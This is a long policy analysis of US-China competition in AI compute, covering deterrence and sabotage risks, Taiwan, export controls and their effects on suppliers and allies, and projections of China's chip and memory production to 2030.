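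Satellites can show how large a data center is but not what its chips are computing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior US officials in January 2025 because its developers had relied more on better methods than on huge amounts of compute. Washington might also overreact to a harmless project. If China bought chips for a national cloud service, Washington might mistake this for a dash to superintelligence and sabotage it needlessly.

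Hidden projects would increase the risk of sabotage or war. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory because secret data centers may be hard to find. It warns that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. Five such sites would have as many chips as OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

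Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research, in which many AI agents develop the next generation of models by themselves, as the red line. No lab had reported reaching that point by December 2026. Progress toward it was gradual. The success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks had risen since March, but no particular rate is an obvious reason to attack, and a rival would struggle to learn the true figure. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* describes such lines as impossible to monitor in their current form.

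Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid. But it is easier to recognize an attack on the grid than to tell when AI research, which labs do every day, has crossed a line.

Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja consider frontier projects more vulnerable than he does, because they depend on fragile supply chains and on enormous sites that give off too much heat to hide easily underground. They may be right about a project that needs one giant site today, but attacks would become harder as labs learned to train models across many smaller sites.

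A cyberattack on an American lab might escalate much further. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear review said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. The danger grows if labs become good at stopping hackers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that a rival could then make threats only with missiles, which would be extremely unstable.

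Some of the critics therefore recommend the opposite of MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, but Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make the American AI industry resilient enough that attacking it would be pointless. Mazarr agrees with Frelinger and Mueller, and argues that the United States and the Soviet Union avoided war with each other because neither could win by striking first. Resilience removes one reason to attack data centers. But it also leaves a rival that fears domination with fewer ways short of war to prevent that, so it works best alongside some limit on the lead.

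In the basic game-theory model in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. This result depends on the model's assumed payoffs, and real governments also have to worry about escalation. Both countries seem likely to prepare to sabotage each other's AI projects, since intelligence agencies do this kind of work anyway, but it is much less certain that the threat of sabotage would make either country stop its own projects.

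### Taiwan

TSMC makes almost all of the world's leading AI chips in Taiwan, which China claims as its own. Chinese leaders wanted control of Taiwan long before AI mattered, so chips would be at most a secondary factor in a decision to go to war over it.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the compute strategy makes an attack more likely, because Beijing might act against Taiwan if it believed that American companies were close to AGI and were using chips from TSMC. Bauschard cites a similar warning from FP Analytics and adds that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window".

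Export controls also reduce what China would lose in a war. If China could buy its best chips from TSMC in Taiwan, it would have a reason to keep TSMC's factories running. If only its rival can buy those chips, destroying the factories hurts the rival more. This is a serious argument, but China would still lose something, because its companies buy many less advanced chips from Taiwan and TSMC made most of the Nvidia chips they smuggle or rent.

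A growing American lead may do little to raise the risk of a Chinese attack on Taiwan. American dependence on TSMC gives Washington a stronger reason to defend the island, which makes an attack riskier for China. Closing TSMC's factories would not affect the chips already in American data centers. If the American stock stopped growing and China doubled its own every year, China would need about three years to catch up. Doubling would be hard without TSMC, since an analysis cited by Anthropic puts Huawei's 2026 production of computing power at only 4% of Nvidia's. Capturing the factories intact would not help China much either, because they need Dutch machines and foreign materials to keep working.

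Overall, cutting China off probably makes an attack slightly more attractive than selling to it would. The effect could become large if Chinese leaders expected American AI to become decisive within a year or two. New chip factories in the United States would reduce the damage China could do by attacking Taiwan, but they might also weaken the US government's reasons for defending the island.

### The Royal Navy and the oil embargo

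In 1889 Britain adopted a rule that its navy should have at least as many battleships as the next two largest navies combined, then those of France and Russia. Neither country attacked Britain to stop it from building more. Germany began a large naval program in 1898, and Britain responded by building faster. By 1912 Britain had given up the two-power rule and aimed for 60% more of the newest battleships than Germany had.

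The British lead contributed to an expensive arms race, but Germany did not launch a preventive attack on the British fleet. Fearon's account of 1914 instead stresses German fear of Russia, whose army was growing quickly. He doubts that this fear caused the First World War by itself, but he thinks it made German leaders more willing to risk war. They feared Russia, which was catching up, more than Britain, which had been ahead for decades.

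The leader can also be tempted to attack. In 1904 Admiral John Fisher suggested to King Edward VII that the Royal Navy destroy the German fleet in port before it grew too strong, but the king thought Fisher was mad.

Battleships were easier to count than AI abilities are to measure, and they took years to build, so each side usually had time to respond. Britain also kept its lead mostly by building more ships and did not cut off its rivals' steel, so American chip controls are more like the oil embargo on Japan.

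In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japanese assets, which in practice ended oil sales. Britain and the Dutch government in exile took similar steps. Japan had bought about 80% of its oil from the United States and had roughly two years' supply in storage. Its leaders could give up much of what they had conquered, or seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies while their navy still had fuel. They chose war and attacked Pearl Harbor in December.

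This case fits Fearon's model well. Japan's position was getting worse every month, American shipyards were building a much larger navy, and Japanese leaders did not trust Washington to offer acceptable terms later.

China's situation is much less desperate than Japan's was under the 1941 oil embargo. Japan's navy was burning through its oil, whereas China keeps the chips it has and continues to add more despite the controls. Japan was also already fighting a major war and could hope to capture working oil fields. Neither Japan nor the United States had nuclear weapons then, while both China and the United States have them now. The embargo led to war within five months, while four years of chip controls have led to trade retaliation. The precedent would become more relevant if Washington found a way to stop China's computing power from growing.

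### What war games and Chinese reactions show

In a board game about AI, teams represent governments and technology companies. The game's developers have sometimes seen government teams that believed they were falling behind use military force to stop the leader from deploying extremely powerful AI, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress in these games but did not stop it, and they made the situation less stable.

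The games are useful for finding ways a crisis could begin, but they are poor evidence of how likely one is. Players don't lose their country if they make a mistake, and they have to imagine AI powerful enough to be worth fighting over.

Chinese reactions suggest less alarm so far. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts don't think China will soon face a severe strategic disadvantage. They expect gradual competition in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model. This view fits China's policy of spreading AI through its economy, and Xi's call in November 2026 for coordination on AI safety. The reports are weaker evidence about Chinese military plans, which the government would not publish.

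Individual American advances can still cause alarm. After Anthropic released Mythos Preview, one Chinese cybersecurity analyst complained that the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun" while China was still sharpening its swords. Anthropic quotes this remark to show how much the lead matters. The remark also shows that one product can make the gap feel much wider overnight, even when the average lag is a few months.

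### Whether a clear lead is safer than a close race

Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression, and it warns that a close race would be destabilizing. A weaker country is indeed unlikely to start a war it expects to lose. In a close race, both governments might believe that a little more effort would put them ahead.

Fearon's model supports part of this argument. The table uses the same assumptions as the earlier example, with δ at 0.9 and B's losses from fighting equal to one year's worth of everything in dispute.

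| A's chance of winning now | A's chance from next year | Does B attack? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | No |
| 50% | 80% | Yes |
| 80% | 85% | No |
| 90% | 95% | No |

B attacks when a close rival is about to pull away. It doesn't attack a state that is already far ahead, because it would probably lose, or an equal that will remain an equal. A clear lead therefore deters attack once it exists, but the United States would first have to widen its lead from four to seven months. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The faster the United States could turn such a lead into military power, the more reason China would have to act before the United States gained it.

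Nuclear weapons are the main reason to expect China to hold back even during that period, because they would make a war far worse than the one in the table. China's restraint would be weakest if its leaders came to believe that American AI could disable their nuclear forces. Washington could reduce this risk by not using AI for that purpose and letting China verify it, but neither government has yet agreed to such inspections.

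## How the strategy splits supply chains and strains alliances

The compute strategy has drawbacks even if China never retaliates. American export controls have given Chinese companies a reason to replace American chips and put Washington at odds with some of the governments whose help it needs. China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls, but the controls brought that industry many more customers. American chip designers have so far lost less than they warned they would, because buyers elsewhere want more AI chips than the factories can make.

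### How one market becomes two

A company that buys AI chips also writes software for them and hires engineers who know that software, so it is reluctant to change suppliers. Before the controls, Chinese developers had little reason to buy from anyone but Nvidia, whose chips were faster and whose software most programmers already used.

The risk of a cutoff changes that decision. Suppose a Chinese company saves $30 million a year by using Nvidia chips instead of Huawei's, but a sudden cutoff would cost it $100 million in rewritten software and lost time. It should switch to Huawei once it thinks the yearly chance of a cutoff is above 30%, even if the cutoff never comes.

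Every company that switches to Huawei makes the next switch easier, because Huawei earns more money, fixes the faults that customers report, and can spread its development costs over more chips. If this reduces what the next company saves by using Nvidia to $10 million, a 10% risk is enough to make it leave. Lifting the controls later may not bring these customers back, because they have already paid to move.

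AP's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) reports that official sales in China have moved far in this direction. Nvidia's Jensen Huang gave the first figure below, and the brokerage firm Bernstein gave the others.

| Period | Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market | Huawei's share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | about 95% | not given |
| 2025 | about 40% | about 40% |
| 2026, forecast | about 8% | about 50% |

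The forecast leaves about 42% for other suppliers, most of them probably Chinese.

The split is less complete than these shares suggest. Analysts told AP that Chinese developers still rely on Nvidia chips to train their most advanced models, although DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to Huawei's chips in April 2026. The shares probably also leave out smuggled chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that Nvidia chips together drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China despite the restrictions.

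### What American suppliers lost

In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied the American suppliers of Chinese companies that Washington had put on its export control lists. They matched 92 listed Chinese entities with their suppliers and compared each supplier with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customer. The comparison runs from three years before a listing to three years after it.

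| Outcome for American suppliers | Change after a customer's listing |
|---|---|
| Chinese customers dropped, not counting listed ones | 50% to 75% more |
| New Chinese customers | 60% to 68% fewer |
| Customers in the US and allied countries | No significant change |
| Revenue | 8.6% lower |
| Employees | 6.6% fewer |
| Share price, within 20 days | 2.5% lower |

The average supplier lost $857 million in market value as share prices fell, and the 156 suppliers in that part of the study lost about $130 billion in total. Suppliers also went further than the law required by cutting ties with Chinese companies that Washington had not listed, probably because they feared new listings or illegal resale.

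Critics of the controls argue that lost sales leave American companies with less money for research, which would weaken the lead the controls are meant to protect. The New York Fed results only partly support this, because profits fell but capital spending did not fall significantly, and research spending is not among the main outcomes. Estimates of lost research tend to come from models such as the one in ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025), which assumes scenarios such as a 25% or complete break with China.

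The study also covers listings from 2010 to 2022, mostly before the AI chip rules, and Nvidia's position since then has been unusual. In November 2026 the company reported a 103% rise in quarterly revenue, according to *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026). In 2025 Huang complained that China's $50 billion AI market was effectively closed to American companies. Nvidia's revenue in early 2026 was nearly $82 billion a quarter, or $328 billion a year, so even winning that entire market would have added only about 15%.

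The actual loss is probably smaller still, because while factories can't meet demand, Nvidia can sell in the US the chips it can't sell in China. That would change if supply caught up with demand. It also does little for companies that sell chipmaking tools, since China is one of their major customers.

Buyers outside China may also avoid American suppliers because they fear that future rules will reach them. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* offers one possible sign of this, the New York Fed finding that affected suppliers gained no new customers in allied countries. That is weak evidence, because buyers there may not have needed more of the same products. Governments' reactions, described below, are better evidence.

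### Whether China would have replaced American chips anyway

Anthropic argues that China's drive for self-reliance began before the controls. Beijing had launched its Made in China 2025 industrial plan and a national chip investment fund years earlier. Anthropic also sees little evidence that Chinese chipmakers will challenge the American lead. It cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's progress toward self-sufficiency, though that executive had an interest in getting the chips.

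The dates are right, but foreign controls can still make it easier for a government to build an industry it was already trying to build. If Huang's figure is accurate, Nvidia still had about 95% of the market after years of Chinese industrial policy. Beijing could fund chipmakers, but it had not persuaded many Chinese developers to use their products.

The New York Fed study helps separate the two causes because it compares listed Chinese companies with unlisted ones, and Beijing's plans applied to both. After a listing, the targeted companies dropped American suppliers and added Chinese ones, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Chinese industrial policy alone can't easily explain the difference between the two groups. Washington may have listed companies that Beijing was already pressing hardest to buy Chinese, but the two groups had not been diverging before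 the listings. The study doesn't show whether the new suppliers were as good as the old ones.

Weaker evidence suggests that the controls also encouraged China's open-weight models. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) studied GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It counted how often users copied projects related to language models around four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022 and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. Copies rose by 0.143 per project per week among users classified as Chinese, about twelve times the rise of 0.012 among those classified as American.

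However, they inferred each copy's country from the time of day, counting every copy made in 18 of the 24 hours as Chinese and the rest as American. If the times are in universal time, as GitHub's usually are, the "Chinese" group includes the whole European working day and the American morning. DeepSeek also released its V3 model within five weeks of the December 2024 controls, which could by itself explain some of the copying.

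Jin and colleagues also found that after October 2022, Chinese researchers published more papers, relative to Americans, on getting by with less computing power. They counted papers rather than measuring their share of all AI research, and China's total output of AI research was growing quickly, so some of the increase would have appeared in almost any area of AI. Beijing had promoted open-source software since at least 2015, so the controls may have strengthened an existing policy here as well.

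By early 2025, US officials no longer disputed that the controls would encourage Chinese self-reliance. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes faster self-reliance as a downside they had implicitly accepted. Their new aim was to make China build its chip industry without foreign help and to keep its products out of other countries.

Whether the controls are worth that drawback depends on when AI becomes decisive. Anthropic expects the years up to 2028 to matter most. If so, a Chinese chip industry that matures in the 2030s because of the controls will arrive too late to matter much. Jeffrey Ding expects AI to take decades to spread, and he argues in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that on this timeline the drawbacks of the controls matter more and their benefits are smaller. China would have time to develop its own advanced chips and rearrange its supply chains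 so that later controls no longer hurt.

### Whether selling chips would keep China dependent

Huang has long argued that Washington should let Nvidia sell to China within limits. He says Chinese developers would then keep building on American technology, and Huawei would have fewer customers and less reason to improve. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reported that he repeated this to Congress on December 1, 2026, shortly after Nvidia reinstated him. He warned that banning all sales would push China to expand its own industry. Nvidia would profit from the policy he recommends, but the New York Fed results suggest that he is right about how Chinese buyers respond to a ban.

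Chinese state media say much the same. Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) quotes experts who expect American pressure to speed up China's move to domestic chips. Anthropic suspects that official claims of this kind are meant to influence American policymakers.

The usual reply to Huang is that Beijing won't allow the dependence he hopes for. When Trump agreed to sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing had already begun encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips instead. Nvidia said in November 2026 that it had stopped shipping the H200 to China.

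Beijing's reaction partly supports Huang's reasoning. Chinese officials would have less reason to discourage the use of American chips if those chips did nothing to hold back Huawei, though they may also fear another cutoff. Many Chinese companies and universities still want the chips, and demand in China exceeds supply. Selling to China might therefore have preserved its dependence on American chips in 2022, when Chinese buyers had no reason to distrust the supply. By 2026, sales were more likely to add to China's computing power while Beijing continued to support Huawei.

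Dependence is also hard to turn into much leverage. The United States can use it only by threatening a cutoff, and a credible threat gives buyers a reason to find another supplier. In the earlier example, the Chinese company leaves Nvidia when the risk of a cutoff passes 30%, whether or not Washington carries out its threat.

### Pressure on Dutch and Japanese toolmakers

American controls on chipmaking tools work poorly if foreign companies can sell the same tools. The New York Fed study found that non-American suppliers of listed Chinese companies earned more revenue after the listings, especially suppliers in US-allied countries. Some large Chinese companies bought lithography machines from ASML for years before the Dutch government restricted those sales too.

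The main dispute in 2026 was about maintaining chipmaking machines in China. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are not allowed to service machines in China's advanced chip factories. ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can still do so, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. Many of these machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, an older method than EUV. SMIC can make fairly advanced chips with them by printing a layer in several steps, although this raises costs and produces more defects. Without parts and repairs, its output would eventually suffer.

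Japan and the Netherlands have restricted spare parts and upgrades but, as of early 2025, had refused to restrict servicing. According to Rhodium Group, their toolmakers argue that Chinese engineers, many already trained on the machines, would quickly take over the work, and that foreign companies would then lose sight of what happens inside Chinese factories. The toolmakers also want to keep the revenue, but their argument is plausible for routine repairs. It is less convincing for parts that only the manufacturer can make.

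Members of Congress want to force allies to match American controls through the MATCH Act, which they introduced in April 2026 with support from both parties. The draft text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), would give the U.S. government 60 days to identify the tools that matter most and allied governments 150 days to bring their controls into line. If allies made no progress, Washington would apply its own controls to their companies, unless it granted a national security waiver for more time.

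Senator Ricketts's office (2026) defends the bill as fair to American toolmakers, since foreign competitors now sell tools that American companies may not. The New York Fed evidence supports that complaint. The bill's sponsors have since narrowed it, but a later version still restricted sales of ASML's DUV immersion machines to all of China, according to Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*. ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales (IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026)).

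Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, reported in November that the Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners. Congress had not passed the bill by early December. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* doubts that Washington can simply align other governments' export controls with its own, and calls the idea "politically ambitious and operationally ambiguous".

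If Washington acts alone, Dutch and Japanese companies can take over some of the business that American companies lose, and China keeps its supply. If Washington forces its allies to follow, it risks a quarrel with the Netherlands, whose ban on exporting EUV machines to China is probably the most valuable control of all. The Netherlands is unlikely to reverse that ban out of anger, because it has its own security concerns, but it could enforce American rules less eagerly or refuse the next request.

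### Countries in the middle

The Diffusion Framework of January 2025 showed how a plan for global control can divide allies. Ten of its 18 favored partners were EU members, while the other 17 EU members, including Poland, would have faced caps. A company in Germany can normally send a server to Warsaw as freely as to Munich, but under the framework the Warsaw shipment could have required an American license. Rhodium Group described this as "fracturing the EU's internal market". Washington never enforced the framework, so the damage it would have done is unknown.

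Malaysia is under the most immediate pressure. Much of its data center business was built with American chips, and part of it was built for Chinese tenants, whom the November 2026 rule restricts. Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, presumably the four that the rule treats as high-risk. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they can't deliver servers already ordered. Data center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and banks have put loans on hold.

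If these reports are accurate, suppliers have again gone further than the law, which requires licenses but doesn't ban all sales. For a supplier, losing some Malaysian sales is much better than risking an investigation in Washington. The Malaysian government has little control over that decision, and it may not change even if most local companies follow the rules.

India and the Gulf states were also in the framework's middle tier. Neither is on the November rule's high-risk list, so India's position has improved for now. In the United Arab Emirates, G42's break with Huawei shows that controls can also draw a country closer to the United States. The controls had this effect because Huawei could not offer chips of similar quality in similar numbers. The result will be harder to repeat if Chinese supply improves.

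A different American order may have done more to make allies worry about depending on the United States. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get licenses before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. The order covered models, not chips, but it showed allies how quickly the United States could cut them off.

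Governments can respond by paying for data centers under their own control, an approach often called sovereign AI. Woodward and Rogoyski think this is realistic for running models, but that most countries could not train frontier models this way. They estimate that the cost of leading models multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a national budget that could pay for one frontier model today would cover only a twelfth to a quarter of the cost of one in two years. They recommend sharing facilities within a region, negotiating guarantees of access, and keeping open-weight models as a backup. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Rhodium Group also expects middle powers to struggle on their own and thinks combining their markets may work better.

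National ownership changes who can interrupt a service. If a French hospital rents computing power from an American cloud company, a US government order could cut off its access overnight. If the hospital uses French-owned Nvidia chips, Washington can block new chips but can't easily switch off the ones already in France. A French-owned data center would still count toward the US and allied share of the world's computing power. It would reduce only the share that American companies own, which would weaken some of Washington's influence over what the chips run.

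### Chinese models on American chips

Countries that want a backup for American models will often choose Chinese ones, because Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models. They can run these models without Chinese chips. Bresnick, Feldgoise and Dohmen (2026) point out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American-owned data centers rent capacity to companies that offer Chinese models to users around the world. At least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. Nvidia publishes tools that help customers run Chinese models on its chips.

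China can't make enough AI chips for its own companies, let alone for foreign customers. But when a Chinese developer publishes a model, American companies will supply the chips and electricity to serve it in Brazil or Indonesia. Bresnick and his co-authors say this brings Chinese developers revenue, although it is probably modest when others can run the published model without paying. The larger benefit may be influence, since programmers in those countries learn to build on Chinese models.

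The remote-access rule does little about this, because the company renting the chips is usually an American or other non-Chinese one that has downloaded a Chinese model.

The number of providers shows that the models are available, but not how much people use them. Jin and colleagues found that American and Chinese researchers mentioned Chinese open-weight models in papers at broadly similar rates, but that the models hardly appeared in American patents. This may be because American companies avoid them in products, or because lawyers prefer not to mention them. Anthropic, which competes with these models, says that businesses have been slow to adopt them and that Chinese labs are starting to keep their best models private. Two months after Anthropic wrote this, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a very large model whose parameters it planned to publish within days.

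Ding concludes that there is no purely American or Chinese set of AI technologies. For example, Perplexity, an American AI company, lets subscribers use Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Export controls are dividing the chip market, but the market for models remains mixed. A country with most of the world's chips can still lose users to a rival's software.

Washington could ban American cloud companies from offering Chinese models. Stopping people from using the models would be much harder, because the parameters are already public and anyone with enough Nvidia chips can run them. Running them will get easier as other countries own more data centers.

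## How long the lead can last

The American lead in compute will end if China gets enough chips to catch up. It could also stop mattering if Chinese developers can match American models with far fewer chips. The lead in chips will probably last past 2030, but it does much less to hold back Chinese models, because any given ability takes less compute to achieve every year and Chinese labs can learn from American models.

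### Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030

In December 2026 Rhodium Group projected the compute gap under two American policies. Under a "transactional" policy, Trump makes deals with Beijing, and Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud providers. Under strict enforcement, Washington shuts off smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licenses. Rhodium gives two possible results for 2030 under each policy, depending on how fast China expands its own chip production.

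| Policy | Chinese chip production | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 | Yearly growth of Chinese compute relative to American | Lead in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | Slow | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 12% faster | 1.8 years |
| Transactional | Fast | 7 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 33% faster | 1.2 years |
| Enforcement | Slow | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 11% slower | 3.1 years |
| Enforcement | Fast | 12 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 34% faster | 1.8 years |

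The ratios are Rhodium Group's, and the last two columns are calculated from them. A fall from 12 to 5 in three years means the ratio shrinks by a factor of about 1.34 a year (the cube root of 12/5). If American compute multiplies by 2.5 each year, Chinese compute has to multiply by about 3.35 to produce that fall. The lead in years assumes that China's stock is growing 2.5-fold a year in 2030. If growth is slower than that, the same ratio will mean a longer lead.

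Even in the worst case for the United States, it would have three times as much compute as China in 2030. If the growth rates in that case continued, China would catch up around 2034. Nobody can forecast chip production that far ahead, but China would take the lead this decade only if something happened that none of the four cases covers.

In these scenarios, American policy and Chinese production affect the 2030 ratio about equally. If Washington enforces its controls and Chinese production stays slow, the United States leads 17 to 1, meaning China has 6% as much compute. That rises to 20%, or a 5-to-1 American lead, if either Washington switches to making deals or Chinese production takes off. So controls could still make a large difference, but they can't preserve a 12-to-1 lead by themselves.

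Rhodium Group expects policy to end up somewhere between the two. Its ratios exclude allied countries' compute. Judging by deliveries since 2022, adding all other countries' compute to the American side would raise the ratios by at most about a quarter.

### How many chips China would have to make

When stocks of AI chips grow 2.5-fold a year, 60% of all chips are less than a year old, so the ratio of Chinese to US stocks soon approaches the ratio of their new supply. Under enforcement, China would have to add about 6 units of compute for every 100 the United States adds between 2027 and 2030 to reach Rhodium Group's slow case, and about 21 to reach its fast case.

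The best-known estimate of Huawei's output is well below both. In December 2025 Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who wants to keep the export controls, compared the two companies' published plans (*China's AI Chip Deficit*). McGuire multiplied each chip's performance by the number the company might make.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
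| Huawei's chips, high case | 0.8 million | 2 million | 4 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

In McGuire's median case, which assumes half as many Huawei chips as the high case, the share is under 3% and falls to 1% in 2027. Anthropic quotes the high-case figures of 4% and 2% without labeling them as such, so it understates its own argument on this point.

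These figures cover only Huawei. If other Chinese designers together sell nearly as much as Huawei, as Bernstein's forecast for 2026 suggests, China's total output in 2027 might be 4% of Nvidia's in the high case. That is still less than Rhodium Group's slow case requires, especially since Americans also buy chips from Google and Amazon. Either McGuire is too pessimistic about Chinese factories, or Rhodium Group expects a big jump after 2027.

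Sales figures from 2026 are closer to McGuire's estimate. Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue for the year, according to *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* in Tom's Hardware. Nvidia's annualized revenue was about $328 billion, so Huawei's expected revenue was about 3.7% of Nvidia's. Revenue is a rough guide to computing power, because the two companies charge different prices and Nvidia also sells other products.

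China also has to keep up with improvements in chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the speed of Nvidia's data center chips on 16-bit numbers doubles every 1.43 years, or grows 1.62-fold a year. If Huawei's chips improved that fast, China would have to double the number it makes every year for its computing power to grow 3.35-fold a year. If they didn't improve, it would have to more than triple the number every year.

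### Lithography and yield

Huawei's chips may improve slowly because SMIC can't buy EUV machines. McGuire thinks SMIC is stuck at the "7-nanometer" generation of manufacturing, which Nvidia last used for the A100 in 2020. Nvidia's best chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025, and under the published plans they would be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027.

Huawei's chips for 2026, the Ascend 950 series, have less rated processing power than the 910C they follow. Epoch AI reports that Huawei replaced the 910C's two dies of about 665 square millimeters with two of about 400. Huawei probably did this to raise the yield, the share of dies that work. If defects fall randomly on the silicon, the yield is *e*^(−*DA*), where *D* is the number of defects per square centimeter and *A* is the area of the die in square centimeters.

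At 0.2 defects per square centimeter, for example, 26% of the larger dies would work, compared with 45% of the smaller ones. By using the smaller dies, Huawei would get about 70% more working silicon from each wafer, but each chip would be weaker. Feith testified in June 2026 that the Ascend 950PR, then three months old, still trailed Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

The change of design also suggests that China can make fewer chips by itself than Huawei's earlier output implied. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC. The roughly 3 million TSMC dies that Huawei obtained through a proxy would be enough for 1.5 million 910Cs, most of the 1.8 million in McGuire's high case for 2025 and 2026.

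SMIC is also slow. Tom's Hardware reports a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished, packaged Ascend chip, while TSMC takes three months for similar chips. At that pace, a wafer that SMIC starts after April 2027 will add nothing to China's compute that year.

The evidence for faster growth comes mostly from factory capacity. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei is also building its own factories, and export controls don't cover all of them.

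A wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 square millimeters, enough for 32 two-die chips at a 45% yield. A quarter of SMIC's 2027 capacity could then supply about 7.7 million chips a year, nearly twice McGuire's high case. All of it could supply about 31 million, or perhaps 15% of Nvidia's computing power. With 0.5 defects per square centimeter, these chip totals would fall by 70%. SMIC also has other customers, including Huawei's phone business. Still, with decent yields, China may have enough wafers to well exceed McGuire's forecast.

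A Chinese EUV machine would change much more. In 2025 CSIS wrote that Huawei was reportedly testing a prototype that makes EUV light by firing lasers at drops of tin, much as ASML's machines do. The aim was to make 5-nanometer chips in 2026 and reach volume production in 2027. A second project uses electron beams to make the light.

Those dates look optimistic. ASML shipped its first EUV prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers didn't use EUV in volume until about 2018. Chinese engineers know that the technology works and can study how ASML did it, so they may need much less time. But even half of ASML's twelve years would put volume production after 2030.

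China could also find a way around EUV. CSIS points out that Chinese carmakers came to lead in electric vehicles without mastering combustion engines, and that IBM and Bell Labs spent heavily on X-ray lithography because they expected ordinary optical methods to fail. China may bet on the wrong replacement too.

### Memory

For now, China has a worse shortage of high-bandwidth memory than of processors. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it couldn't get enough memory. At two dies per chip, that is about a third of the chips it could have made with enough memory.

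This memory is difficult to make because it is a stack of 8 or 12 thin chips, and one bad layer can ruin the stack. If each layer has a 95% chance of working, 66% of 8-layer stacks will work but only 54% of 12-layer ones.

Reports from 2026 disagree about how soon CXMT, China's largest memory maker, can supply it:

- CXMT planned to begin mass production of HBM3, the generation used in the H100, during 2026. It had reportedly sent samples to Huawei and others, and Chinese toolmakers were developing machines to assemble the stacks (Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*).
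- Its HBM3 was still in testing and probably wouldn't reach mass production that year, according to Korean industry sources in Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*.
- CXMT has started "risk production" of the next generation, HBM3E, according to Notebookcheck. These are trial runs with negligible yields, and they leave CXMT about two generations behind its Korean rivals. But CXMT has a record of going straight from early tests to mass production.

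Huawei has also developed its own memory with CXMT. The Ascend 950PR's memory moves 1.6 terabytes per second, a third as much as the H200's. Huawei scheduled the 950DT, whose memory moves 4 terabytes per second, for the last quarter of 2026. The number of 950DTs that reach customers in 2027 will be one of the best early signs of whether China is on the fast path or the slow one.

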